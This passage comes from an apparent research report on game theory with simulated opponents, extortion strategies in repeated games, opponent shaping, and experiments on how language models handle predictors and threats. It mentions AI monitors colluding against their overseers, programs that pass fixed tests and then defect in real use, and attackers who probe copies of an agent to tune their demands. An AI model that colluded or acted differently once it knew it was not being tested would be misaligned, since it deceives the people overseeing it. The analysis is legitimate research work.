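A player who can't prove anything about a program may still be able to run it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

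In their main example, simulation helps both players. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers to have its AI manage the money. An honest AI would make a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble would share equally, but Bobble could instead have it steal the whole $150,000. Alice expects theft and walks away. Now suppose she can spend $7,000 to simulate the AI first. In one equilibrium of the new game, Bobble's AI steals 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Blind trust earns her an average of

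0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250

and simulating earns her

0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250

so she has no reason to change the mixture. Bobble makes $25,000 by being honest. Stealing succeeds only when Alice doesn't look, so it earns one sixth of $150,000, which is also $25,000. Both are better off than if she had walked away, although her walking away without looking is still an equilibrium too.

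Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In the following game, that player chooses a row, the other player chooses a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with Left whatever the reader does, so the reader chooses Down and gets 2. But if the other player knows that the reader will simulate it before choosing, it picks Right. The reader's best response is then Up, which gives the reader 1 and the other player 2. When simulation is free, this outcome and the original are both equilibria. If someone pays the reader to simulate, the original is no longer an equilibrium.

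The agent that reads the other side's policy loses because it chooses second. Kovařík and colleagues note a similar effect in Chicken, where a driver who always reads the other's choice gives up the equilibrium in which the other swerves. A policy-honoring agent can avoid this by refusing to adapt to what it reads, but then it again risks a crash.

These results assume that the simulation reveals the exact act. A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), lets the other side's program randomise in ways the simulator can't predict. In its example, Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob each make $20,000, and if it isn't, she loses the $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn how often it is honest. Once she has paid, she will trust any robot that is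 honest at least 83.3% (100/120) of the time, so Bob builds one that only just qualifies. On average, she then gains nothing from trusting it and doesn't recover her $2,000. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and without simulating she refuses the robot's request.

Bob uses his visible policy to exploit Alice's willingness to accept anything better than nothing, but he ends up losing the deal. Alice does better if she can also choose to trust the robot partially, in a way it can't detect. Suppose that under partial trust each side makes $10,000 if the robot is honest, and Alice loses only $25,000 if it isn't. She then prefers full trust only if the robot is honest at least 75/85, or 88.2%, of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he usually builds a robot that meets this threshold. Alice then makes about $5,900 on average, which is enough to pay for the simulation.

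### Experiments with visible policies

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can use them to test these ideas experimentally. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by checking whether models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

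They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code as input and played a ten-round game, after which each model could read the other's program and write a new one. Each pairing had ten runs of ten such cycles. The researchers told some models to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid gain a point for each coin they collect, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses two points.

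The cooperative models lost points to the other two kinds, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. The cooperative models often wrote defenses against what they had seen in their opponents' code, and the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents despite their instructions. The programs relied on reading code mostly in the first cycle. After that, the models mainly adapted to how the opponent had played.

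The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of model spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were each stable. The models could rewrite their programs after every cycle, so the experiment tests visible policies better than it tests lasting commitments.

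Glass wrote nine policies in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads the other's policy and then either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Each extra unit matters less to a player than the last, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as the dictator loses by giving one. For each of the 81 pairings, Claude Opus 4.6 read both policies and decided what the dictator's policy required. Two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the pairings. The last column below lists the policies that took everything from a policy that shared with them.

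| Policy | Shares with | Score | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 59.1 | None |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they share with everyone | 59.0 | None |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 | None |
| Conditional cooperator | Those who reciprocate cooperation | 56.3 | Chivalry |
| Anti-exploiter | Those who seem kind or cooperative | 55.6 | Coalition |
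| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 | Coalition |
| Intelligence | Those whose choice depends on the recipient in a complex way | 52.9 | Coalition, Chivalry |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 | Coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish |
| Selfish | No one | 40.4 | None |

Some visible policies were therefore exploited. Generous was exploited the most, with four of the other eight policies taking from it. Anti-exploiter was also exploited, because it checked whether a policy seemed kind in general, not how that policy would treat Anti-exploiter itself. The three highest-scoring policies weren't exploited. Exploiting others didn't guarantee a high score, though. Selfish scored lowest because only Generous ever shared with it.

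Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperators and punish takers, yet they took from each other. The coalition punishes Generous for rewarding takers, while Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. In Glass's simulated populations, about 80% of starting mixtures ended with the coalition's norm in force and 20% with Chivalry's. Average welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes. This conflict resembles the one between the two AIs with different standards of fairness, except that here each side could read the other's policy in full before acting.

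Glass's game also guarantees that each player does what its published policy requires. Real agents may see only part of each other's policies. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case with eight fixed programs, including DupocBot, playing the prisoner's dilemma. They measured transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the available information removed. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency.

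Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of at least 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With a requirement of 50%, cooperation began at 0.14 when the information concerned the opponent's behavior and at 0.07 when it concerned the opponent's code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

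More cooperation can be bad for the people who deploy the agents. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems meant to check each other's work. If each system gains by reporting the other but both prefer that neither reports, cooperation between them is collusion against their overseers.

Partial transparency also makes DupocBot exploitable. The version that works from probabilities can correctly prove that most of the programs it might be facing would cooperate, and then meet one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general limit. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A program meets this condition if its partner can examine it only through a fixed set of tests and it can distinguish those tests from the real encounter,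 because it can then pass every test and still defect.

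## Extortion in repeated games

Agents that meet repeatedly don't need to read each other's code, because each can watch what the other does and respond. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can use a simple rule to claim most of the gains from cooperation. An opponent that keeps trying to improve its own score will go along with this. Many theorists had thought that repeated interaction favored fairness. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of 1980, the most successful program was tit for tat, an equally simple rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

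### How one player can dictate the terms

In each round of this prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose Alice and Bob play an unlimited number of rounds, and each cares about their own average payoff per round. Alice's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with her move listed first.

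Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, which is why they call these rules "zero-determinant strategies", but a shorter argument gives the same result. Let *v*(CC) be the share of all rounds that end in CC, and *p*(CC) the probability that Alice cooperates after such a round, and likewise for the other results. Alice cooperates in a share *v*(CC) + *v*(CD) of all rounds. Apart from the first round, every round follows another, so this share must also equal the sum of *p* × *v* over the four results. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

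(*p*(CC) − 1) × *v*(CC) + (*p*(CD) − 1) × *v*(CD) + *p*(DC) × *v*(DC) + *p*(DD) × *v*(DD) = 0.

Bob's moves affect how often each result occurs, but he can't break this equation, and Alice chooses the four numbers that multiply the *v*'s. To extort him, she picks an extortion factor χ and makes each multiplier proportional to

(her payoff − 1) − χ × (his payoff − 1)

for that result. With χ = 3, she can divide each value by 26:

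| Last round | Her payoff − 1 | His payoff − 1 | Value of the formula | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The left side of the equation is now 1/26 of the formula's long-run average. Since it must be zero,

her average − 1 = 3 × (his average − 1).

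Any divisor of 13 or more gives valid probabilities and enforces the same relation.

If Bob always defects, Alice soon stops cooperating permanently, and both average 1. If he cooperates at random half the time, he averages 1.52 and she averages 2.56. If he always cooperates, 7/11 of the rounds end in CC and 4/11 in DC, so he averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and she averages 41/11, or about 3.73. He can't do better, and a longer memory doesn't help him, because the equation holds however he chooses his moves.

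Alice can also set Bob's average anywhere from 1 to 3. If she cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, he averages exactly 2 whatever he does. She can't fix her own average in this way. Press recalls in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, that he found the first of these strategies because his search program kept crashing. He had written it on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which isn't true against such an opponent. The game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak replied that they had known about strategies that fix the opponent's score, but not about the extortionate ones.

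### Who is exploited

Suppose that Bob has always defected, cooperates once, and then goes back to defecting. In the round where he cooperates, he gets 0 points instead of 1. Alice cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and each time she cooperates while he defects, she has a 1/2 chance of cooperating again. She therefore cooperates 7/13 times on average, and each time he gets 5 points instead of 1. This gains him an average of 28/13 points, so cooperating once earns him a net 15/13, or about 1.15 points, and earns Alice three times as much.

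A player that makes small changes and keeps whatever raises its own score will therefore start to cooperate. In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, such players always ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner 3.94 and the learner 1.59, but they did not prove that this must always happen. They call the learner an "evolutionary" player. Sigmund and Nowak objected that a single player adapts and only populations evolve.

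The learner treats Alice's strategy as a fact about the world, much as an updateful agent treats a blackmail letter it has already received. But if Bob thinks Alice chose her strategy with his response in mind and might change it, he can hold out for better terms. Press and Dyson point out that this makes the repeated game an ultimatum game, in which Bob rejects Alice's division by refusing to cooperate. Alice may lower χ in response if she is watching, but Bob gains nothing by resisting if she has set her strategy and "gone to lunch", in their phrase.

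The thresholds here are this report's own estimates. Bob gets 1.91 per round by giving in, 1 while he defects and waits for fair terms, and 3 once Alice offers them. If he can ignore the rounds lost while waiting, refusing is better when the chance that she backs down is above about 45%. As with blackmail, a more modest demand is harder to refuse. At χ = 2, Bob gets 2.25 by giving in, so the chance must be above 62.5%.

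Whether an agent that gives in is being exploited depends on how Alice would have treated a known refuser. If she would have played fair, the agent's policy loses it about 1.09 points per round under the measure that lets adversaries adapt. If she would have extorted everyone, full cooperation was the agent's best policy.

Alice also has to stick to her strategy and leave Bob to adapt, as in a commitment race. A commenter on a LessWrong post by teageegeepea pointed out that someone who switches strategies after 100 disappointing moves is not playing a zero-determinant strategy. If Alice and Bob both commit to χ = 3, each must have three times the other's surplus over 1, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. They then defect against each other forever, which is the equivalent of the crash in Chicken.

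Press suggested a better use for this power when both players understand it. Each sets the other's average score at 3. If one cheats, his score doesn't improve, because the other player controls it. She can then lower his score by as much as he lowered hers, and for as long. They don't have to retaliate after each move, as they would with tit for tat, so they have time to negotiate.

### Extortion in evolving populations

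In a population where successful strategies spread, an extortioner increasingly meets other extortioners. Suppose everyone plays everyone else with χ = 3, and each gets 1. A newcomer who always cooperates gets 1.91 from every opponent. Each extortioner gets 3.73 from the newcomer but only 1 from the others, so in a population of *N* its average is 1 + 2.73/(*N* − 1). The newcomer therefore does better than the extortioners when *N* is greater than 4.

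Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund reported in 2013 that extortion is unstable for this reason. More cooperative strategies can invade a population of extortioners, although extortion can still succeed in small populations or when extortioners change their strategies more slowly than their opponents. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, by Hilbe, Nowak and Arne Traulsen, reports that extortion in large populations is a temporary stage on the way to cooperation.

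Unconditional cooperators aren't stable either. They get 3 from each other, but an extortioner among them gets 3.73. Generous zero-determinant strategies do better. They enforce the same kind of relation between the players' scores, but measured from 3 instead of 1. The generous player therefore never scores more than its opponent, and scores less whenever the two fall short of full cooperation. The opponent still does best by cooperating.

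Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered an extortionate strategy and a generous one in a 2012 rerun of Axelrod's tournament. According to Dyson's summary in the Edge discussion, the extortionate entry won many of its matches but had a low total score, while the generous entry won few and scored high. In the usual evolutionary models, a strategy spreads because of its score, regardless of how many opponents it beats, which counts against Dyson's conclusion that defection wins in evolution. Later work by Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies evolve under a wide range of conditions.

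Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze also found zero-determinant strategies unstable in general. *The Art of War* reports that they identified an exception for players that can recognize their opponents and treat their own kind differently. An extortioner that cooperates with its own kind scores 3 in those games instead of 1, which removes the main weakness of extortion. Copies of an AI system might recognize each other easily, so the population results offer less protection against them than against animals or people.

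### Experiments with people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 people from a first-year biology course at two German universities. Each person played 60 rounds against one of four computer strategies, two extortionate and two generous, with factors of 3 and 1.5 in each pair. Participants didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Each round paid 50, 30, 10 or 0 euro cents, which is a tenth of the payoffs above in euros.

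A participant could earn the most against any of the four programs by cooperating in every round. The extortionate programs beat every human opponent, but people cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs. Over the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous ones.

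| Program | Factor | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 23.7 cents |

In theory, the strongest extortioner would have earned about 37 cents per round from fully cooperative opponents, but it earned roughly half that. Its opponents averaged just under 13 cents, when full cooperation would have earned them about 19. Each 10-percentage-point drop in their cooperation reduced their own earnings by 1.1 cents per round and the extortioner's by 2.9 cents.

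Hilbe and colleagues doubt that 60 rounds were too few for people to learn that cooperating with extortioners would earn them more. The generous programs were equally complicated and offered similar incentives, yet cooperation with them rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortioners, it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase that could have been due to chance. People mostly returned what they received, cooperating 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. More than half said afterwards that concern for equality had influenced their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) reanalyzes the same data and also casts doubt on the idea that people were learning only to maximize their own payoffs.

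The participants could not have changed the program's strategy, so their resistance cost them money and gained them nothing. But they didn't know that, and a habit of resisting makes sense if most extortioners are people who will adjust. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reported the opposite ranking of extortionate and generous strategies. Other researchers have since noted that people may give up punishing an extortioner if they know it is a preprogrammed computer. A policy-honoring agent would do the same, since refusal can't influence an opponent that is unable to respond.

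Extortion also does better when players differ in power or rewards. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that it readily emerged among people who differed in strategic power. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* studied human extortioners who earned a bonus for outdoing their partners. Some partners eventually stopped trying to discipline them, although the partners' occasional defections still reduced the extortioners' earnings.

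### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

The people in these experiments resisted extortion without a worked-out strategy. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for fixed strategies that resist it systematically. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner who raises χ against it always lowers her own average payoff. Her best response is then to lower χ toward 1, the value at which the two players split the payoff equally.

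Generous zero-determinant strategies turn out to be unbending. One of them cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 after CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move listed first. It enforces

its average − 3 = 2 × (the extortioner's average − 3).

The extortioner enforces her own relation at the same time, and only one pair of averages satisfies both. Solving the two equations gives her (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1):

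| χ | Extortioner against a full cooperator | Full cooperator | Extortioner against the unbending player | Unbending player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

As the extortioner demands more (a higher χ), her payoff rises toward a limit of 4.33 against a full cooperator but falls against the unbending player.

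The unbending player gives up some payoff for this protection when the extortioner doesn't adjust. At χ = 3 it gets 1.40, about half a point less than a full cooperator but more than the 1 it would get by always defecting. By the same rough calculation as before, the unbending strategy does better than giving in if the extortioner has more than a 32% chance of switching to fair terms, whereas constant defection needs 45%. A policy of refusal can therefore sacrifice less payoff if it reduces an extortioner's profit gradually and doesn't cut off all cooperation.

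Some unbending strategies are not generous in this sense. Chen and Fu found several classes of unbending strategy, and one includes PSO Gambler, which other researchers had produced with an optimization algorithm. PSO Gambler always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates about 52% of the time after its opponent betrays it and 12% after mutual defection, and never cooperates after betraying its opponent.

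They also found that an extortioner can end up behind her opponent if the players' combined payoff is lower when one betrays the other than when both defect. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she loses to "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move if the result was good and changes it otherwise. Both players then average less than they would by always defecting, and the extortioner does worse the greedier she is.

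Press and Dyson studied a learner facing a fixed extortioner. Chen and Fu reversed the roles and let a self-interested learner adjust to a fixed unbending player, in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4. Unbending zero-determinant strategies always led the learner to full cooperation, but against some strategies in PSO Gambler's class, the learner could end up defecting permanently, depending on how it started. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) likewise finds that an unbending player can steer a broader family of learners toward fairness.

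If both players learn, the faster learner may gain at first but can lose influence over the eventual outcome. Chen and Fu found that players could learn quickly and still enforce fairness as long as they stayed somewhat unbending.

In simulations of finite populations, unbending strategies were more common than average, and extortion almost vanished when selection was strong. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studied full cooperators, extortioners and PSO Gamblers in populations where individuals interact with their neighbors. The long-run share of PSO Gamblers stayed almost constant as the extortion factor rose, which limited the damage to cooperation.

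### Language models facing extortion

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2014 experiment with five small open language models. Three were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model played 50 games against each of the same four programs. Each game lasted 30 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers told every model the number of rounds and asked it to maximize its total score.

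The table shows how much more a model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. It also shows how much less the model cooperated just after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Both differences are in percentage points.

| Model | Type | More cooperation with generous programs | Less cooperation after betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
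| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

For people in the 2014 experiment, the first difference was about 34 points, close to DeepSeek's. Llama did the opposite of what people do, cooperating more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

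Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and easy to exploit. That fits Llama, but cooperating with an extortioner is not by itself a mistake. The models had been told to maximize their scores, and cooperation earns the most against an extortioner that never changes its strategy. The clearer failure is that neither model adjusted much to the kind of partner it had.

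The reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection with extortioners, so the extortioners gained little from them. But the models' written reasoning suggests that they weren't deliberately refusing extortion. Qwen often calculated the value of a single round. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 4*p* + 1, which is always more. This calculation assumes that the model's own moves can't affect *p*. A model that reasons this way will also miss the gains from cooperating with a generous partner.

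The researchers then reminded two of the models that maximizing the payoff of one round might not maximize the total. Qwen's first difference rose from 53 to 80 points. Qwen cooperated steadily with generous programs and still quickly stopped cooperating with extortioners. Llama's difference barely changed, from −12 to −10. A single sentence in the prompt therefore made one small model behave much like a player with a policy against extortion, even though cooperating fully with these extortioners would have earned it more. Larger models may behave differently.

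### Steering a model that is still learning

An extortion strategy relies on the opponent to learn, but it doesn't adjust as the opponent learns. In opponent shaping, a more active method, one agent learns how its behavior changes what another agent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts this method to language models under the name ShapeLLM.

The experiment used two copies of gemma-2-2b, a very small model, both trained by reinforcement learning. One copy, the learner, updated its parameters after every 20-round game to improve its own score. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games. It also saw a running count of how often each result had occurred across those games, and was rewarded for its total score over all five. It could therefore learn to make moves that lowered its own score at first but made the learner more cooperative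 later.

The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. When two ordinary learners trained together, they ended in mutual defection with 1 point each. When a learner trained with a shaper, the shaper averaged 3.96 after training and the learner averaged 0.10. With these payoffs, no extortion strategy can average more than 3.67 against an opponent that keeps its own score at 1 or above. An extortioner has to leave its opponent some reason to cooperate, but the shaper left the learner with much less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by defecting.

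During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. By then the learner hardly ever defected, which is probably why it didn't learn that defecting had become better, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The method also worked in other games. In Chicken, when two ordinary learners played each other, one of them ended up swerving, though which one varied, and they averaged 2 points each. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and got 2.98, while the learner got 1.01. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss and a player who chooses at random can't be beaten on average, the shaper won almost every round.

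The shaper succeeded against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In a control experiment, one of two ordinary learners received a count of the earlier results in the current game. Each still ended with 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information alone was not enough to reproduce the shaper's success.

Shaping can help both sides when their interests mostly agree. In the stag hunt, two players each get 4 if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Pairs of ordinary learners usually ended up hunting hares and averaged 1.30, while a shaper and a learner averaged 3.96 each.

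The experiment used one small model, which could only choose between two moves and could not talk to its opponent. The learner was also unusually exposed because it updated its parameters after every game, using only its results against the shaper. A deployed model whose parameters don't change can't be shaped this way, although one that keeps training on its interactions could be. As in the population models, the side that changed more slowly had the advantage.

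### From repeated games to single threats

An extortioner in this sense offers a real gain from cooperation and keeps most of it, much like the driver who asks the dying hitchhiker for $999,999. This is not a threat as this report uses the word, because a player who refuses the terms gets 1, the payoff for mutual defection, which is no worse than if the two had never cooperated.

Refusing is also less risky in a repeated game, where a player loses a little each round and can give in later if the extortioner shows no sign of changing. In mechanical blackmail, a single refusal can cost $1,000,000, and the agent can't find out beforehand whether the blackmailer would back down. The 32% and 45% thresholds above depend on a long future in which to recover the early losses, so they don't apply to a one-time threat.

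Repetition also lets the two sides learn each other's policies by watching. In a single encounter, the adversary has to rely on a forecast, a published policy or the agent's reputation. Jung and colleagues also had their models play single rounds against strangers. The reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when told that future opponents would see their choice than when told it was anonymous, and the instruction-tuned models cooperated 3.9 points more often. Making choices public can replace some of the pressure to cooperate that a repeated game creates, at least for some models.

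Extortioners can also benefit from making their demands visible, if those demands still leave the other side better off. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) reports an experiment with an asymmetric game, in which one player in effect offered the other a share of the gains by choosing a probability of cooperating. Extortionate players who cooperated often enough got more cooperation when their partners could see this probability than when their partners saw only the results.

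As in repeated games, refusing a single threat benefits the agent only if the other side responds to the agent's policy. An extortioner who has fixed her strategy and stopped watching doesn't respond to it, and neither does the blackmailer who picks her victims by nationality.

An attacker with access to copies of an agent may not need repeated encounters with the real one. It could try different demands on the copies until it found the largest one they would accept, then make that demand of the real agent once. The real agent would face a single threat from an attacker that had already played many rounds against its policy.

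## How current language models respond to predictors and threats

A language model with fixed weights has a policy in the literal sense, because the weights determine how likely it is to give each answer to each prompt. An attacker with a copy can measure that policy by experiment. The model is policy-honoring only if its policy is also roughly the one that looks best before any evidence arrives, so that it pays the driver after reaching the city and refuses a blackmailer who predicts it well enough. Most of the evidence on whether deployed models behave this way is indirect.

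### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

Caspar Oesterheld and coauthors introduced the main set of test questions, now called DTBench, in 2024. It covers problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's choice carries information about what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test skill and have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no correct answers.

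The best models answer nearly all skill questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If such a model refuses to pay Omega, it has probably not misunderstood the problem.

Attitudes are harder to interpret. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal post on LessWrong, the 2024 paper found that models with more skill were also more likely to take one box. The post's own check of models from early 2026 found that all of them did. But an updateful agent that follows evidential decision theory takes one box too, since it has seen nothing that settles what the second box holds. Three cases from earlier sections do separate the theories, assuming that the driver and the predictors are honest and accurate:

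| Agent | Hitchhiker, once in the city | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-honoring | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Updateful, evidential | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Updateful, causal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A model with a general tendency to pay, or to refuse, would not match the first row. But few of the attitude questions resemble these cases. A member of the team behind the question set explained in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an Anthropic model, that evidential and updateless theories agree on nearly everything in it. The team found 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory, and only two of them distinguish updateful from updateless agents. The team tentatively plans to measure updatelessness separately.

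That count leaves out some questions that mix decision theory with other considerations. In one, an assistant notices that Alice's training program will make her AI agent behave more as causal theory recommends, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a causal answer, but it may only reflect a view about what assistants owe their users.

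Models also state which decision theory they prefer. In the research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. An agent that followed this theory would pay an honest Omega. But a model can learn to prefer a theory from the many people who argue for it online, and still not follow it when the model has something to lose.

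### Cooperating with a similar agent

A more practical test is whether a model changes its behavior when it learns that another agent thinks as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a figure for its similarity to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had found in *CoopEval*.

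| Model | Effect of a higher stated similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Cooperation rises from 0% to 100%, which it reaches at a similarity of 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None; it always defects |
| GPT-4o | It chooses more or less at random, and cooperation rises slowly |

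Another model searched the models' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Concern for their own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent, so the six models in the first row were not being generous. As similarity increased, the models more often argued that two similar reasoners will make the same choice, an argument that appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, so it defected even at 100% similarity.

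Kundu and colleagues formalize the argument about similar reasoners. Two players who follow the same strategy are in equilibrium at similarity *b* if neither expects to gain by switching when the other would make the same switch with probability *b*. At *b* = 0 this is the usual Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's strategy as fixed. At *b* = 1 the players must choose the strategy that is best for both when both follow it.

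The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the section on extortion can illustrate the values in between. If both players have been cooperating, one who starts to occasionally defect gains 2 each time, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the other player starts doing the same, the first player loses 3 each time, by getting 0 instead of 3. Cooperation is therefore stable if 3*b* is at least 2, which means a similarity of at least 67%. When Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs, the models' behavior shifted much as the definition predicts, and it matched the prediction more closely when the models used more reasoning effort.

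Similarity had less effect in other games. Cooperation was much harder to sustain among more than two players, and in Chicken and the stag hunt the similarity figure mattered mostly when it was low. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described how much the players differed instead of how much they had in common.

An adversary can exploit this kind of cooperation by lying about the similarity figure. Suppose a share *t* of the agents that claim high similarity will make the same choice as the model, and the rest always defect. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns the model an average of 3*t* and defecting earns it 1, so it should cooperate only if more than a third of such claims are true. If it cooperates regardless of that share, each liar gets 5 and the model gets 0, whereas both would get 1 if the model defected.

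Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable. When models read the other player's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as high, so an adversary might only have to imitate their way of reasoning to seem similar.

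The result means that some models treat their own choice as evidence about a predictor's forecast or a copy's choice. A model that never did so, like GPT 5.4 mini in this experiment, would have little reason to refuse a blackmailer on the grounds that she had predicted its answer. But a model can cooperate with a copy without being policy-honoring, because cooperating doesn't require giving weight to a branch that the evidence has ruled out.

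### How training can remove this cooperation

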